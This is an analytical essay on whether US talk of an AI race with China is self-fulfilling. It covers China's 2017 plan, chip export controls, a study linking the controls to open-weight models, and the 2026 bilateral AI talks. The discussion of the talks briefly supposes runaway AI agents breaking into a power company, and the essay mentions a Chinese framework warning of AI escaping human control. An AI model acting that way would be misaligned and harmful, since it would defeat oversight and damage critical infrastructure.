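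### What prompted the 2017 plan

The Chinese plan that alarmed Washington in July 2017 was probably not a response to American talk of a race, since most of that talk began as a reaction to the plan. Chinese officials were responding to Western technology and to American planning. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Go comes from China, and many experts had thought computers would need another decade to master it. Two professors who advised the Chinese government told The New York Times in 2017 that the defeat had been a kind of "Sputnik moment" for officials, a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

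AlphaGo then beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player ranked first in the world, in May 2017. That match can't explain the decision to write a plan, because China's science minister had said in March that officials were already drafting one.

Between the two matches, the Obama White House published three reports on AI. They recommended more research, better training for workers and attention to safety. One observed that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers on deep learning, but another expected general AI to be at least decades away, and none declared a race. China evidently copied the American strategy without being challenged to a race. Its plan appeared nine months after the first two reports, and its opening argues that the major developed countries are making AI a national strategy for competitiveness and security.

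China also had its own reasons to pursue AI. Its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy already included it, so AlphaGo and the American reports probably raised the priority of an existing policy.

### What the chip controls did

Washington began to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. China's most direct response was to replace American chips with its own. It had subsidised its chip industry since long before that, but the controls gave private companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay critical of the controls, describes Huawei's attempt to rebuild the whole supply chain for AI hardware within China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that by November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was complaining of a "paucity" of Chinese orders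 for Nvidia's H200, which he attributed to this effort. "Paucity" was an exaggeration, given Nvidia's autumn sales to China, but Beijing was certainly holding imports back.

China also retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals that Western manufacturers need. After Washington tightened the chip rules again in November 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry threatened further countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports.

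The chip shortage also gives Chinese developers a reason to train models efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first export controls. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word it processes, which greatly reduces the computation. Western developers use the same technique to save money, so the controls don't fully explain DeepSeek's use of it.

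Publishing a model's weights also helps a company that is short of chips. Customers can run the model on their own machines, so the company needs fewer chips to serve them, and outside programmers improve the model for free. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared 189 official open-weight models with 1,792 versions that other people had adapted from American and Chinese originals. In every size class, the best of the adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, and the gain was largest among small models.

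The study is the most detailed attempt to link the controls with China's turn to open models. Its main test uses GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programmers can "fork" somebody else's project, which copies it into their own account so they can work on it. The researchers counted forks in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They measured changes against the week before each event.

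Forks of projects related to large language models rose by 0.143 per project per week in the series the researchers associate with China, and by 0.012 in the American series. The difference of 0.131, about one extra copy of each project every seven or eight weeks, was largest around the export controls. The researchers also compared the change with forks of other software, in case Chinese programmers had become more active overall.

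These numbers are weaker than they look, mainly because the researchers infer a programmer's country from the time of day. They assign every fork made before 18:00 to China and later ones to the United States. If the times are in Coordinated Universal Time, as in GitHub's public archive, the "Chinese" series covers three-quarters of the day, including the whole European working day and the New York morning. The researchers also report the result as a number of forks rather than a percentage, so a series that includes more people will rise more even if interest grows at the same rate everywhere.

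Part of the rise may also be programmers returning to work, since the week before the October 2022 controls was China's National Day holiday. The comparison with other software should remove some of that effect, but the figure of 0.131 doesn't include this correction. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, so programmers may have been reacting to the new model.

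In a second test, Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for efficiency topics such as compression, memory use and running models on small devices. They subtracted the American count from the Chinese count in each quarter and found that the difference rose after the third quarter of 2022. But the difference could rise without any researcher switching to efficiency if China's total research output grew faster than America's. If each country had published 100 such papers a quarter in 2022, and China's total output then doubled while America's grew by half, the counts would become 200 and 150, and the gap would widen by 50.

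Jin and colleagues claim only that the pattern is consistent with a response to the controls, and acknowledge that both governments favoured open-source AI before the controls began. China's 2021 five-year plan had already made open source part of its national digital strategy. Meta had no shortage of chips when it published its Llama models, so companies that trail the leaders may have commercial reasons to release their models openly. The controls probably strengthened a policy that China would have followed anyway, though nobody has shown by how much.

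We would expect these responses from a country that has lost a reliable supplier, whatever it believes about superintelligence, and none of them is a race to general intelligence.

### What the words did by themselves

The most direct testimony about the effect of American rhetoric in China comes from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The Trump administration had just published its AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America who attended the conference, told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said this line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

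The mechanism is plausible. An official who proposes a restriction has to explain why China should accept it while its rival is trying to dominate, just as American supporters of safety laws have to answer questions about China. But this is a second-hand remark from one unnamed person. It suggests that the argument for restrictions became harder to make, but doesn't show that China dropped any rule. That September, China's cyberspace regulator published a safety framework that warned of AI escaping human control, so the advocates had not lost the argument entirely.

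Chinese leaders' public statements mostly reject the language of a race. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang promised to avoid unrestrained competition, which suggests, if he meant it, that American talk had not persuaded him to race. Xi Jinping complained in July 2026 about overstretching national security. The Wall Street Journal, republished by Mint, took this as aimed at the American chip controls, which are policy rather than rhetoric.

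Amodei's September 2026 essay, which asked for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls, is a cleaner case because no new American policy accompanied it. Within two days the Chinese foreign ministry had dismissed such appeals as part of a Cold War playbook. The race framing gave the ministry an easy reason to reject the rest of the proposal, though China might have refused anyway. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) describes the Chinese position this way: Americans who fear their own AI are welcome to slow it down. He compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon.

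The best example of American talk changing a Chinese decision concerns chip sales rather than general intelligence. In July 2025, when Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported the following month that some senior Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. The regulators had other reasons too, including suspicions about the chip's security and a wish to help Huawei. If the report is right, the remarks mattered because Chinese officials learned from them what a particular sale was for, and they made China less eager to buy chips it would need in a race.

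### Could talk of a race make itself true?

According to the self-fulfilling argument, China was not racing to general intelligence when Americans began to say it was. American leaders act on the false belief by spending more and restricting exports. Chinese leaders conclude from this that the United States expects AI to decide who dominates the world, so they start their own programme, which Americans then cite as proof that they were right. For this reason, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The Cairo Review argued in 2025 that this already seemed to be happening, and noted that in 2017 Amodei had warned that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

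Whether the loop matters depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose that the United States raises its effort by 10 units because of a false belief, and that each country then matches half of any increase by the other. China adds 5, the United States adds another 2.5, and so on. The American increase eventually reaches

10 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 13.3

and the Chinese increase reaches about 6.7. If China matches only a tenth of each American increase, the totals are about 10.5 and 1. If both countries match every increase in full, the sum has no limit. The numbers are invented, but they show that a false belief can't create a race by itself. The other side has to respond strongly, and in the same kind of effort.

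China's response does not look strong so far, at least in the pursuit of general intelligence. The government added a clause on general AI to its five-year plan, but it also delayed imports of the chips that would help most. The push to match Anthropic's Mythos was faster and more determined, but it followed the release of a dangerous tool. According to Mint, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend the next two years on AI that can improve itself. That plan closely follows the American laboratories' agenda, but a company that learns from its competitors would follow their research whether or not American politicians talked about China.

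The Cairo Review also describes a way China might respond without racing. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to building general intelligence with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. This scenario depends on whether Chinese leaders believe the American story about decisive advantage. According to the essay, officials in Beijing knew the story but had probably not thought through its implications.

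### The missile gap

People who think the race is a fiction often compare it to the missile gap of the late 1950s. After Sputnik, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Photographs from the first spy satellites helped the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 by September 1961, which was still well above the true number.

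In October 1961 American officials announced that the Soviet Union was behind in missiles. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up the difference. The United States went ahead with its build-up and had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1967. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had as many as the United States. Belief in a gap that did not exist had therefore contributed to an arms race, which is what critics of the AI race fear. It was not the only cause, since Soviet leaders had wanted a large missile force for their own reasons.

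The comparison with the missile gap fails in two ways. The Soviet Union was undoubtedly trying to build intercontinental missiles, and the error was about how many it had, whereas people dispute whether China's government is pursuing general intelligence at all. Analysts could also count missiles in satellite photographs and correct the error within a few years. Satellite photographs can show large data centres, but not whether they are meant for building general intelligence or running chatbots.

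Kennedy told voters that the United States was behind in missiles, whereas Trump says it is ahead in AI. Americans now fear what would happen if China caught up, so evidence of a present lead does little to calm them. Missiles also had no commercial market, and the American government would have built fewer of them without the fear of a gap. American companies would still be building data centres without such a fear, because they can sell the computing power. Chinese leaders would therefore see an enormous American build-up even if nobody in Washington ever mentioned a race.

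### The talks of 2026

Some critics of race framing say it prevents cooperation. The Cairo Review predicted in 2025 that American policy would continue to block progress on an international safety regime. The American and Chinese governments had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI resumed under Trump in 2026, even though his administration constantly spoke of a race.

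Bessent was the chief American negotiator. Earlier in the year, when Senator Bernie Sanders joined two Chinese scientists on a panel to call for cooperation on AI, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. By then, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Transformer, the two governments were already considering official talks that he would lead.

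Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, and that summit led to a Board of Trade. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first formal dialogue on AI in New York on 20 September. Trump and Xi met again in Washington a few days later and in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the May and September meetings together led to an agreement to communicate better about AI risks.

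| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | Successful talks on trade and AI | A first AI dialogue, as part of the trade consultations |
| Washington, late September | A channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | A channel for AI incidents and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | No major military action by AI without a human involved | More cooperation on AI, which should stay under human control |

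Bessent's account of the New York meeting is in The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026), and the Chinese commerce ministry's is in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two are compatible, though the ministry emphasised that AI belonged to the trade talks. The accounts of the Washington summit differ mainly in what they call AI. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, while the Chinese foreign ministry kept using the ordinary term. The American term means AI here, as it does in the administration's other documents.

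The incident channel is meant to let either government warn the other quickly. If runaway AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. By November neither government had said publicly what counted as an incident or who would answer the call. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, previewed the next round of talks in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, carried by Wallstreetcn. It expected the negotiators to discuss how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how soon, and what should happen when a country fails to report one.

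The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ in substance. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account calls for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention military limits. Neither government has explained whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the whole operation. Until one of them does, the agreement is best treated as Bessent's account of the conversation.

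### Did the November exchange take place?

The White House said in September that the new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 8 October the Chinese foreign ministry declined to give a date and referred the question to other departments. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News then reported that both governments had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. On 24 November, the law professor Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

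There is no clear public confirmation that the meeting happened. The leaders discussed AI at their summit in Shenzhen that month, but they had promised a working-level exchange. The negotiators may have met quietly or postponed the session, perhaps because of the new American chip rules. The only confirmed results are one formal dialogue and an agreement to set up a channel.

Even so, the talks show that race framing does not rule out cooperation. They went ahead while Trump was boasting of leading China, and days after his administration had tightened the chip controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead may have made it easier for him to approve the talks. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise set up a hotline in 1963, during their arms race, because both wanted to avoid an accidental war.

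Race framing may still limit what the two sides can agree on. Everything they have discussed so far leaves each country free to develop AI as fast as it likes. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI would not affect the competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. In Shenzhen Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Chan considers anything like an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Race framing is one possible reason, but such a treaty would also require each government to verify what the other was training, and neither has proposed how.
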